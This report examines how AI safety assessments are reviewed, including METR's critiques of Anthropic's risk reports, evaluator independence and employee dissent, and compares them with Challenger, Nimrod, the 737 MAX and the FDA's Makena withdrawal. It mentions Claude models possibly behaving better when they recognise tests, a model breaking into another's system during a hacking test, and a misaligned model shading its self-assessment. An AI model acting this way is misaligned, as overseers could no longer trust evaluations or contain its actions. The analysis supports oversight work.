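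In March, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It was most worried about Anthropic's tests for misalignment, because Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better as a result. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour that METR knew of, which suggested that there might be more. Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, three weeks after the original. METR said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

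A later discovery weakens that support. In August 2026, while Anthropic was gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that its July search for security incidents had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the set included a fourth case of a Claude model getting into someone else's system during a hacking test. This case was from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR's March statement was still correct because it referred to public use, but "no major incidents" is weak evidence if a company hasn't searched its records thoroughly. The July search had covered about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no fifth case of similar severity.

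METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had to rely on the report alone. The staff survey, which included a miscounted answer, provided little evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in question and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field. Anthropic prepared changes to the report, but METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

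Three METR staff members, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reached a similar verdict on the August rating for misalignment, which Anthropic had already raised to "low", in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also "low", mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The private version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. In the pilot, METR had judged the redactions reasonable.

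METR published this review on 20 October. Anthropic's comments led to minor changes but did not alter the review's conclusions. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced reforms to reviewers' access, which did not change the rating.

### Why agreement about one model says little about the next

METR agreed with Anthropic four times, but largely for its own reasons, so its agreement is limited evidence that Anthropic's method works. METR's reasons also get weaker as models improve.

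Suppose an outside reviewer of Larkfield's L2 sees two reasons why it won't cause a disaster. She is 90% sure that the model is too weak. She is only 60% sure that the safeguards would work if it weren't, because she finds the company's argument about them poor. If the two are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.1 × 0.4 = 4%

She therefore agrees with Larkfield that L2 is safe, with 96% confidence. L3 is much more capable, and she is only 30% sure that it is too weak:

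0.7 × 0.4 = 28%

Her opinion of the safeguards has not changed. This weakness made little difference when she reviewed L2, and Larkfield could have treated her criticism as a matter of presentation. For L3 the same weakness is decisive, and Larkfield may have had only a few months to produce a better argument.

METR's other evidence, weeks of public use without a major incident, was available only because METR was writing after the release. Its May review discussed a February report, and by then Anthropic's staff and some customers were using Claude Mythos Preview. Its October review appeared two months after the Risk Report it assessed and four weeks after METR published a summary of its tests of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Reviews this late can improve the next assessment but can't affect the decision they examine.

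METR tests some models before release and has also looked directly for weaknesses in developers' safeguards. In March 2026, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Another METR employee later did the same at OpenAI with someone from the research group Redwood Research. A company learns new facts from this kind of testing, while a review of its written report mostly identifies weak inferences.

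### What METR may see and publish

Anthropic has given METR much more information than the public receives. For the pilot, METR read the unredacted report, a draft of an internal review and sample data from alignment tests, and it interviewed employees. It also had Anthropic complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected its verdict to depend on, though METR couldn't publish the answers. The October 2026 review was much more limited and was based solely on Anthropic's internal Risk Report.

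Anthropic also had the right to redact any part of the October review or veto its publication, but did neither. Even an unused veto makes published reviews harder to interpret, because outsiders don't hear about the reviews a company has blocked. If Larkfield commissioned ten reviews and vetoed the four unfavourable ones, its customers would see only the six favourable ones.

METR did not need the participating companies' approval to publish its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but it sent them a draft a week before the planned date as notice. The companies could withdraw at any point before publication and could redact or anonymise their own information. METR mentioned redactions in the report only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions.

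Anthropic's new arrangement gives METR still more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and can publish their conclusions without a company veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

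In its November study of research acceleration, METR could state its main conclusions freely and say whether any findings depended on redacted material, but it couldn't show readers most of its best evidence. Readers who wanted to settle a disagreement between METR and Anthropic therefore had to decide whose judgement to trust.

### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026 and named METR as an example. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison. Bank supervisors work for the government and have its legal backing, whereas Anthropic could ask METR to leave.

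Gyges also argues that METR is too close to Anthropic. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It takes no cash from developers for its services, but it accepts free access to their models for research, and that access has considerable market value. Ten million dollars of its recent funding came from a programme at the research institute RAND that was funded by Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. The foundation's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and helped write the pilot report that METR reviewed. Gyges adds that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

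METR has disclaimed the role that Gyges says it can't perform. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR says it never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing "meaningful oversight or accountability". This fairly answers the accusation that METR exaggerates its importance, but it doesn't support Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors.

Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition more clearly than the second if, like Gyges, one counts free model access and money received through several intermediaries as dependence. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That should make it less dependent on any one funder, though not if several of its funders have the same connections.

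Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity and not for METR, proposes a remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that relies less on the evaluator's independence. She thinks developers' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so outside investigators should focus on producing evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then check the investigators' reasoning, and a company would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. But her proposal needs the company's cooperation, as the November redactions show.

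The four agreements don't show whether METR is too friendly to Anthropic, because a captured reviewer would have agreed and so would a rigorous one if the risk was low. METR's criticisms are more informative. It published the words "far from adequate" while Anthropic could still have vetoed the review, and few reviewers who wanted to please the company would have written that. A stronger test would be a case in which METR disagreed with the conclusion itself and said so before Anthropic released the model. Gyges's point about authority would still hold, because even a perfectly independent METR would have no power to stop the release.

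### Dissent inside the companies

Employees often know about problems before any reviewer does. METR evidently thought so, because during the pilot it asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

Anthropic's channel for reporting violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy helps an employee who discovers that a team skipped a required test. It helps less if everyone followed the procedure but she thinks the "low" rating is wrong, because she then has no violation to report and can only criticise the draft.

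The Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report, according to thezvi. Its members may have been satisfied, or they may have seen no need for a request because METR was already reviewing parts of the report.

For the pilot, Anthropic also asked its Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in the company's safety arguments, to review the report. Its reviewers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, endorsed the risk level but doubted some of the evidence and arguments, much as METR did. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with both reviews, though not with every concern. They thought more discussion could have resolved some disagreements, but they published the report without waiting for a consensus. The team could therefore improve the report and record its objections, but it couldn't delay publication until the drafters had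 answered them.

One internal critic of the August report was Claude Mythos 5, which was also one of the models under assessment. If Mythos 5 were misaligned, it would have a reason to play down the risk, so its criticism that one section was too reassuring counts for more than praise would have. The criticism doesn't prove good faith, because a misaligned model might criticise the report to look trustworthy. Anthropic could at least check the specific points against its own records.

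OpenAI's dispute with three of its safety researchers concerned staff contact with outside reviewers. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had done it. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

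Both accounts could be partly right. A researcher may share more than the rules allow while doing work the company asked for, and a company may enforce a real rule more strictly against people who annoy it. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what the researchers told METR and what permission they had. OpenAI continued to work with METR. METR published its test of OpenAI's monitoring on 22 October, and OpenAI included METR in its assessment programme in November. But the quality of an outside review depends on how freely employees answer questions. If OpenAI's staff can't tell which answers might get them fired, they will probably say less, even if all three dismissals were justified.

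California's SB 53 requires whistleblower protections at large AI developers. These protections can make it safer for employees to come forward, but they don't oblige the company to change its assessment.

In late November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back.

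These doubts don't directly contradict a published rating, because they concern models the companies haven't released. They may still influence a decision, if only because executives need their researchers' cooperation. But neither company has a rule that an assessment must be reopened when a given number of employees are worried. If eight of Larkfield's eleven analysts threatened to resign over L3, the managers would surely pay attention for fear of losing their staff, but the safety procedure would play no part.

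### Who can compel a change?

Few of the people and bodies who can criticise a safety assessment can force a developer to replace it.

| Who | Strongest power over a safety assessment | Can it force a change? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve a new assessment | Yes |
| OpenAI's chief executive or delegate | Make the final decision on release and remaining risk | Yes, unless the board reverses it |
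| The companies' boards | Reverse a decision at OpenAI; presumably overrule executives at Anthropic | Yes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Request an external review; refuse approval when the marginal argument plays a major role | Only in the second case |
| European Commission | Demand information or a recall under the AI Act | It can force action on a model, whatever the developer's own rating |
| METR | Publish its disagreement, subject to redaction | No |
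| Employees | Criticise drafts, report violations, resign | No |

Outside auditors will soon join this list. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire them and to form internal safety teams by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for all AI), a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed in September. Anthropic cited the Accord when it announced METR's new access. The pledge mentions independent external "auditors or evaluators", which seems to leave companies considerable freedom in choosing whom to hire.

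An Illinois law adopted in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. This answers part of Gyges's objection, because a developer covered by the law won't be able to end its audits by withdrawing an invitation. But a duty to undergo an audit doesn't by itself oblige a developer to accept the auditor's opinion. If Larkfield's auditor concluded that L3's risk was "moderate", the company could still keep its own rating of "low" unless the law, a regulator or its board required a change.

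## Why have safety conclusions in engineering survived contrary evidence?

Spaceflight and aviation used signed safety conclusions, formal reviews and independent advisers decades before AI developers did. After a fatal accident, an official inquiry can usually read the internal memos and question the people who wrote them, so outsiders know far more about how those people handled contrary evidence. Inquiries did this after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.

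### Challenger's O-rings

Two solid rocket boosters helped lift each shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them in segments for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two rubber O-rings, the second a backup, sealed each joint between segments against the burning gas inside. The designers expected no hot gas to reach either ring.

Evidence against the booster joint's design appeared before the shuttle flew. Thiokol had calculated that the joint would close under pressure, but in a 1977 test it opened. Thiokol's engineers didn't expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable", and in 1978 and 1979 he wrote two memos of protest, which his branch chief signed and sent upwards. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found no reply to either. In September 1980 a NASA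 committee accepted the booster's certification.

Hot gas first eroded an O-ring in a space shuttle booster joint on the second flight, in November 1981. A year later, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center accepted that the joint's second ring might not seal if the first one failed, and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so in March 1983 its managers waived the requirement. Despite the reclassification, several of them still believed that the second ring would work in all but the worst cases.

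After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. A ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still sealed in the laboratory, which left a margin of

(0.095 − 0.090) / 0.090 = 5.6%

NASA approved the next flight on this basis. In April 1985 the first ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The backup ring held, though the gas damaged it too. Thiokol had set the maximum on the assumption that the first ring would seal.

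This time Marshall set a review trigger. Lawrence Mulloy, its booster project manager, imposed a "launch constraint", which required his team to resolve the problem or justify flying with it before every launch. He then waived the constraint for six consecutive flights. NASA's rules required Marshall to report such constraints to the shuttle programme's managers, but they apparently never learned of this one. In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, asked for the problem to be marked as closed, although his colleagues were still looking for a solution. When the inquiry asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error.

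### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of Challenger's launch on 28 January 1986 was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier launch, the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints between booster segments had been at 53°F (12°C), and soot had blown past the first ring in two joints. Thiokol had since tested how well the rubber sprang back when the metal around it moved. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

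On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers presented their concerns to NASA by teleconference. Robert Lund, their vice president, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Mulloy disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice.

According to their testimony to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol's staff then left the line to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad, and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour after leaving the line, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether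 anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

Before a launch, a contractor normally had to show that its equipment was ready. Lund testified that on this night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he didn't notice the reversal until days later. Thiokol's engineers couldn't prove it, because they had no data from launches that cold and on every earlier flight one ring or the other had held. Boisjoly admitted on the call that he couldn't quantify his concern. As with Larkfield's L4, the outcome depended on the burden of proof, but here nobody had openly decided to change it.

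Mulloy had some grounds for his position. NASA had no launch rule about the temperature of the joints, and he objected to creating one on the eve of a launch after 24 flights without one. Soot had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold was evidently not the only cause.

The teleconference might have gone differently if someone had plotted all the flights. The participants compared only those with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern between 53°F and 75°F. The inquiry added the undamaged ones. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights could have fallen anywhere among the 24. The chance that they would include all four cold ones is

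ways to pick the other 3 from the 20 warm flights / ways to pick any 7 from 24

= 1,140 / 346,104, or about 1 in 300

The odds look slightly better than they should, because people who had already seen the data drew the dividing line. Even so, Thiokol and NASA had all of these figures before the launch.

The shuttle programme's manager, the launch director and their superior at NASA all testified that nobody had told them about Thiokol's objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

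### The normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), argues that NASA's engineers and managers together came to treat damage as normal. They first treated each new kind of damage as an increased risk, then analysed it, found a local cause and declared it acceptable. That decision became the baseline for judging the next case. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. She rejects the idea that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. No single step looked reckless, and the people involved thought they were following the rules.

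She adds that large organisations hide information without anyone intending it. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior officials depended on what specialists chose to present. After the cold flight in January 1985, for example, an 18-page analysis of the O-rings had been cut to a single chart by the time it reached the top-level review, and the chart didn't mention temperature.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, described the same history as "a kind of Russian roulette", in which NASA lowered its standards because it had got away with the previous flight. Vaughan's account better explains why intelligent people would do this without feeling they were gambling.

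The main objection to her account is that the damage never became normal to everyone. Ray objected from the start. In July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Lund that Thiokol's "mistakenly accepted position" could end in "loss of human life". That October Robert Ebeling, another Thiokol manager, began a report on the lack of progress with the word "HELP!" If the people closest to the rings were this worried, a shared culture can't be the whole explanation. A full explanation must also cover why their worries counted for less than the opinions of those who could sign. The commission's answer was that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer".

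Vaughan's claim that nobody broke any rules is also hard to reconcile with the unreported launch constraint. She has a reasonable reply about Thiokol's engineers, that all but one left the teleconference expecting more damage but not a catastrophe. Her theory seems better at explaining how the official position came to look well supported by 1985 than why it survived direct warnings.

### The Nimrod safety case

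Nobody on the Nimrod project seems to have protested as Boisjoly did. The Nimrod was a patrol aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. According to Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'*, design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed.

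The aircraft already had a safety case, which is meant to find such hazards. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew it up with a project team from the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded in 2009 that if it had been prepared competently, it would have identified the fire risk and the RAF would not have lost XV230.

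He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people who wrote its safety case therefore started from the conclusion that it was safe. To someone already certain that an aircraft is safe, a safety case is only paperwork, and a hazard looks like an item to file.

Thirty years of flying is real evidence, but it is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the whole fleet had faced a 1 in 30 chance of a catastrophic fire each year. The chance of getting through 30 years without one would be

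(29/30)³⁰ = 36%

The record also covered a changing aircraft. The last of the three design flaws dated from 1989, so only about 16 of those years tested the aircraft as it stood when the authors finished:

(29/30)¹⁶ = 58%

A clean record would then be more likely than not, even with a fire due every 30 years on average.

The review also found earlier incidents that should have been a "wake up call". In November 2004, for instance, four months before the team finished the safety case, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, but this didn't lead anyone to question the assumption that the aircraft was safe. Having an independent adviser gave little protection, because an adviser who checks whether the team followed the procedure can still approve a document whose argument is wrong.

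Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, lists "audits of process only" and "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of the military system, and calls the result "paper safety". His review recommended renaming safety cases "Risk Cases". The new name would presumably encourage writers to look for what could go wrong, but a team already convinced of a system's safety could fill in a risk case just as carelessly.

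### The 737 MAX after the first crash

After the first 737 MAX crash, the regulator did investigate the danger and quantify it. Boeing had equipped the aircraft with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically if a sensor indicated that the plane was close to stalling, so a faulty sensor could trigger it by mistake. During certification, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and start to correct it within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator and judged the outcome "catastrophic". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* devotes a section to this episode. Good Morning America reported that the pilots' manual did not mention MCAS.

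On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. Such an order can require operators to inspect or replace a part, change how they fly, or ground the aircraft. This one warned of a possible "impact with terrain" and referred crews to procedures they already had (U.S. House of Representatives memo, 2019), while the aircraft's design stayed the same.

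The FAA then estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. Its analysis, dated 3 December 2018, projected as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or about 45 years:

45 / 15 = one fatal crash every 3 years

The analysis assumed that 99 crews in 100 would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The projection therefore depended heavily on how pilots behaved. If crashes rise in proportion to the number of crews who fail, a failure rate of five in 100 instead of one would raise the projection from 15 crashes to 75. American accident investigators later found that the pilots in both crashes faced many alarms at once, which makes 99 in 100 look optimistic.

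The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 MAX crash* (2019) reports that the agency later said it had used the analysis to validate its decision to issue the directive. Aerospace America reported that the FAA's head told Congress the agency had thought the directive was sufficient. A regulator can reasonably tolerate a high long-term risk for a few months if a repair is coming and an interim measure reduces the danger. But this interim measure relied on pilots recognising and correcting the fault, which the Lion Air crew had just failed to do.

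On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and European regulators did so on 12 March. The FAA at first said it had found no basis for a grounding. It grounded the model on 13 March, after new satellite data and evidence from the crash site pointed to a link with the earlier Lion Air crash. China and Europe had acted because two crashes of a new aircraft looked alike, whereas the FAA had waited for evidence that they shared a cause.

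### Comparing the failures

| | Challenger | Nimrod | 737 MAX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded conclusion | O-ring damage is an acceptable risk | The aircraft is safe | The aircraft can fly while Boeing changes the software |
| First contrary evidence | The joint opened in a 1977 test | Earlier incidents, including a burst duct in 2004 | The 2012 simulator test, then the Lion Air crash |
| Who raised it | Ray, and later Boisjoly and other Thiokol engineers | Nobody clearly connected it to the safety case | Boeing's test pilot, then the FAA's own analysts |
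| Where it failed to change the conclusion | Managers demanded proof of danger and didn't tell their superiors | The authors assumed safety before they looked for hazards | Officials relied on the directive and on pilots' reactions |

These failures call for different remedies. A safe way to object would have helped Boisjoly but done little for the Nimrod, where hardly anyone had an objection. More analysis might have saved the Nimrod, whereas the FAA already had an alarming analysis and needed a rule about how much risk it would accept while it waited for a repair.

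Hindsight makes all three cases look simpler than they were. An inquiry starts from the part that failed and works backwards, so it collects the warnings about that part and ignores the many others that were not followed by a failure, such as engineers' concerns about shuttle parts that never failed.

The 737 MAX figures show another effect. Between the FAA's analysis and the second crash there were 97 days. At the projected average rate, the chance of a crash in that time was only about

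15/45 × 97/365 = 9%

It should have been even lower, because the fleet was much smaller in early 2019 than it would later become. The FAA may have been unlucky, or its estimate may have been too low. The second crash makes it more likely that the estimate was too low, but it had not yet happened when officials made their decision in December. One can still criticise them for accepting such a risk with passengers on board, and this would be just as fair without a second crash.

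The argument that warnings are clear only in hindsight is weaker for Challenger, because the inquiry's table shows gas or heat reaching O-rings on eight of the nine flights in 1985. Vaughan argues that the warnings looked weak or mixed at the time because most launches had no booster problems, but this is a fair description only of the early years.

### NASA's formal dissent process

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003, after a piece of insulating foam hit its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and NASA had grown used to it. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, and managers turned them down. Days after the accident, the programme's manager held up a piece of foam and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it". Vaughan compares this to what the manager's predecessor might have said about O-rings before the Challenger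 accident.

NASA has since written a dissent process into its rules for managing space projects. A team member can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or formally dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their different positions and what each recommends. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is told of the dispute. The manager's decision becomes part of the project's record, and the dissenter can appeal up to the head of NASA. Engineering and safety specialists also have lines of authority separate from those of the project managers, who have to meet the schedule.

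Under these rules, Boisjoly could have escalated his objection above Mulloy if NASA had applied them to its contractors. But the rules don't establish whether a launch must be proven safe or proven unsafe, so a manager who wants proof that it is unsafe can still reject a well-documented dissent.

The evidence that the process works comes mostly from individual flights. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both opposed the next shuttle launch because of the remaining risk from foam. Their objections reached NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, whereas Boisjoly's never got that far, but Griffin overruled them. They recorded their objections but didn't appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The shuttle returned safely in July, but that doesn't show that Griffin was right, just as 24 earlier safe landings hadn't shown that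 the O-rings were sound.

In February 2009 engineers could not explain why a valve had broken on the previous shuttle flight. A review lasting nearly 14 hours ended without approval to launch, and the shuttle flew in March after more analysis. This is better evidence that doubts can stop a launch, though the engineers raised theirs in an ordinary review and didn't need the formal dissent process. Judging that process would require knowing how many dissents NASA's staff have filed, how many changed a decision and how many people kept quiet. Ebeling had thought that Thiokol should stop shipping boosters until it solved the problem, but he told the commission that he had not said so to the right people.

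## How do regulators of medicines, food and nuclear plants reopen their conclusions?

NASA's dissent process starts only when somebody objects. Some regulators have procedures that can start without an objection, because an approval required a further test or because the law sets a date for a review. In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used such a procedure to withdraw its approval of Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature births.

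### Makena's conditional approval

Makena was a drug for women who had already had one premature baby. The evidence for it came from a trial of 463 women between 1999 and 2002, in which 37% of those on the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55% of those on a placebo. Delaying birth is meant to help the baby, but the trial was not designed to test whether it did. In 2006 the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 5 that birth before 37 weeks was not an adequate stand-in for illness and death among newborns.

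FDA's *Briefing Materials Supporting CDER's Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Makena* (2022) reports that the agency's drug centre twice found the application insufficient. By the third review, in 2010, new research had shown that babies born only slightly early were at more risk than full-term ones, so the centre accepted the measure it had previously doubted. Another reason for caution was that the drug may have looked good because the placebo group did unusually badly. The trial's planners had expected 37% of the women on placebo to give birth early, which turned out to be the rate among the women on Makena.

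The FDA approved Makena in February 2011 through accelerated approval, a route for drugs that treat serious conditions. This route requires evidence that a real benefit is "reasonably likely", and the manufacturer must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. Makena's second trial had begun in 2009 and eventually enrolled 1,708 women in nine countries. Researchers randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo, and neither the women nor their doctors knew which they were getting.

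| Outcome | First trial: Makena / placebo | Second trial: Makena / placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Birth before 37 weeks | 37% / 55% | 23% / 22% |
| Birth before 35 weeks | 21% / 31% | 11% / 12% |
| Birth before 32 weeks | 12% / 20% | 5% / 5% |
| Newborn died or had a serious complication | 11.9% / 17.2% (calculated afterwards; could be chance) | 5.4% / 5.2% |

### The argument over the failed trial

Covis, which owned Makena by then, accepted that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit to babies, but argued that it had enrolled the wrong women. Most were in Russia and Ukraine, and their risk of premature birth was much lower than that of the women in the first trial. With fewer premature births to prevent, the trial would also have had more trouble detecting a real effect.

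A statistician on the advisory committee replied that this would matter if the results had at least leaned in Makena's favour. They did not. In the placebo group, 29 of 560 live-born babies died or had a serious complication. At the same rate, the number among the 1,091 babies in the Makena group would have been

1,091 × 29/560 = 56

The actual number was 59. The FDA also looked separately at American women, Black women and women with several risk factors, and found no effect in any of these groups.

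Covis proposed keeping the drug for a higher-risk group, based partly on an analysis of 87 women from the second trial. The FDA objected that the company had selected one of its higher-risk groups partly by how often women on placebo gave birth early at each hospital. Suppose a drug has no effect, so 22 women in 100 give birth early with or without it. By luck, the placebo group has 30 early births per 100 at one hospital and 14 at another. An analyst who keeps only the first hospital will find 22 early births per 100 with the drug and 30 without it, and conclude that the drug prevents about a quarter of early births.

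At a public hearing in October 2022, the committee voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not verified a benefit to newborns. On whether the evidence as a whole showed that Makena prevented premature births, 13 members voted no, one voted yes and one abstained. The member who abstained pointed out that nobody had shown the drug to be ineffective either, and several of those who voted no agreed with her. The statistician said "We just don't know" and thought they were "back to square zero".

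Their votes differed from hers because of the burden of proof. The question was whether the evidence showed that Makena worked, so a member who didn't know had to answer no. On the night before Challenger's launch, not knowing had counted in favour of going ahead.

The FDA's drug centre also asked what it would have decided in 2011 with all the evidence now available, and concluded that it would have refused approval. This test gave Makena no advantage for already being on the market. The law allows but does not require the FDA to withdraw a drug in these circumstances, so the committee voted separately on whether Makena should stay on sale during another trial. It voted 14 to 1 against.

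### Who decided, and how long it took

The FDA's drug centre had approved Makena and now argued for its withdrawal, but it did not make the final decision. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes the arrangements. Celia Witten, who presided over the hearing, came from a different FDA centre. The agency's acting head had stepped aside in 2021 because of her earlier involvement, and her successor made the decision with the chief scientist. According to Pink Sheet's *Accelerated Approval*, the FDA kept the officials who would decide separate from the drug centre until shortly before the final decision.

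| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 3 February 2011 | |
| Company announces that the second trial failed | 8 March 2019 | 8 years 1 month |
| First advisory committee vote | 29 October 2019 | nearly 8 months |
| Drug centre proposes withdrawal | 5 October 2020 | 11 months |
| FDA grants a hearing | 18 August 2021 | 10 months |
| Hearing | 17–19 October 2022 | 14 months |
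| Withdrawal | 6 April 2023 | 5½ months |

The trial took most of the twelve years, but the FDA's procedure, which its rules call "expedited", took another four after the result. The manufacturer had 15 days to request a hearing, and the agency took ten months to grant it. Witten then spent over a year dealing with disputes about documents, choosing the committee's temporary members and deciding what to ask them. Congress changed the procedure in December 2022, though not for cases already under way.

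Makena stayed on sale throughout, but many doctors stopped using it before the FDA acted. Covis told the hearing that use had fallen by 45% since the trial's publication. As Perrone reported in *FDA orders immediate withdrawal of only drug approved for preterm birth prevention* (2023), the company had repeatedly tried to keep the drug on the market while it did more studies.

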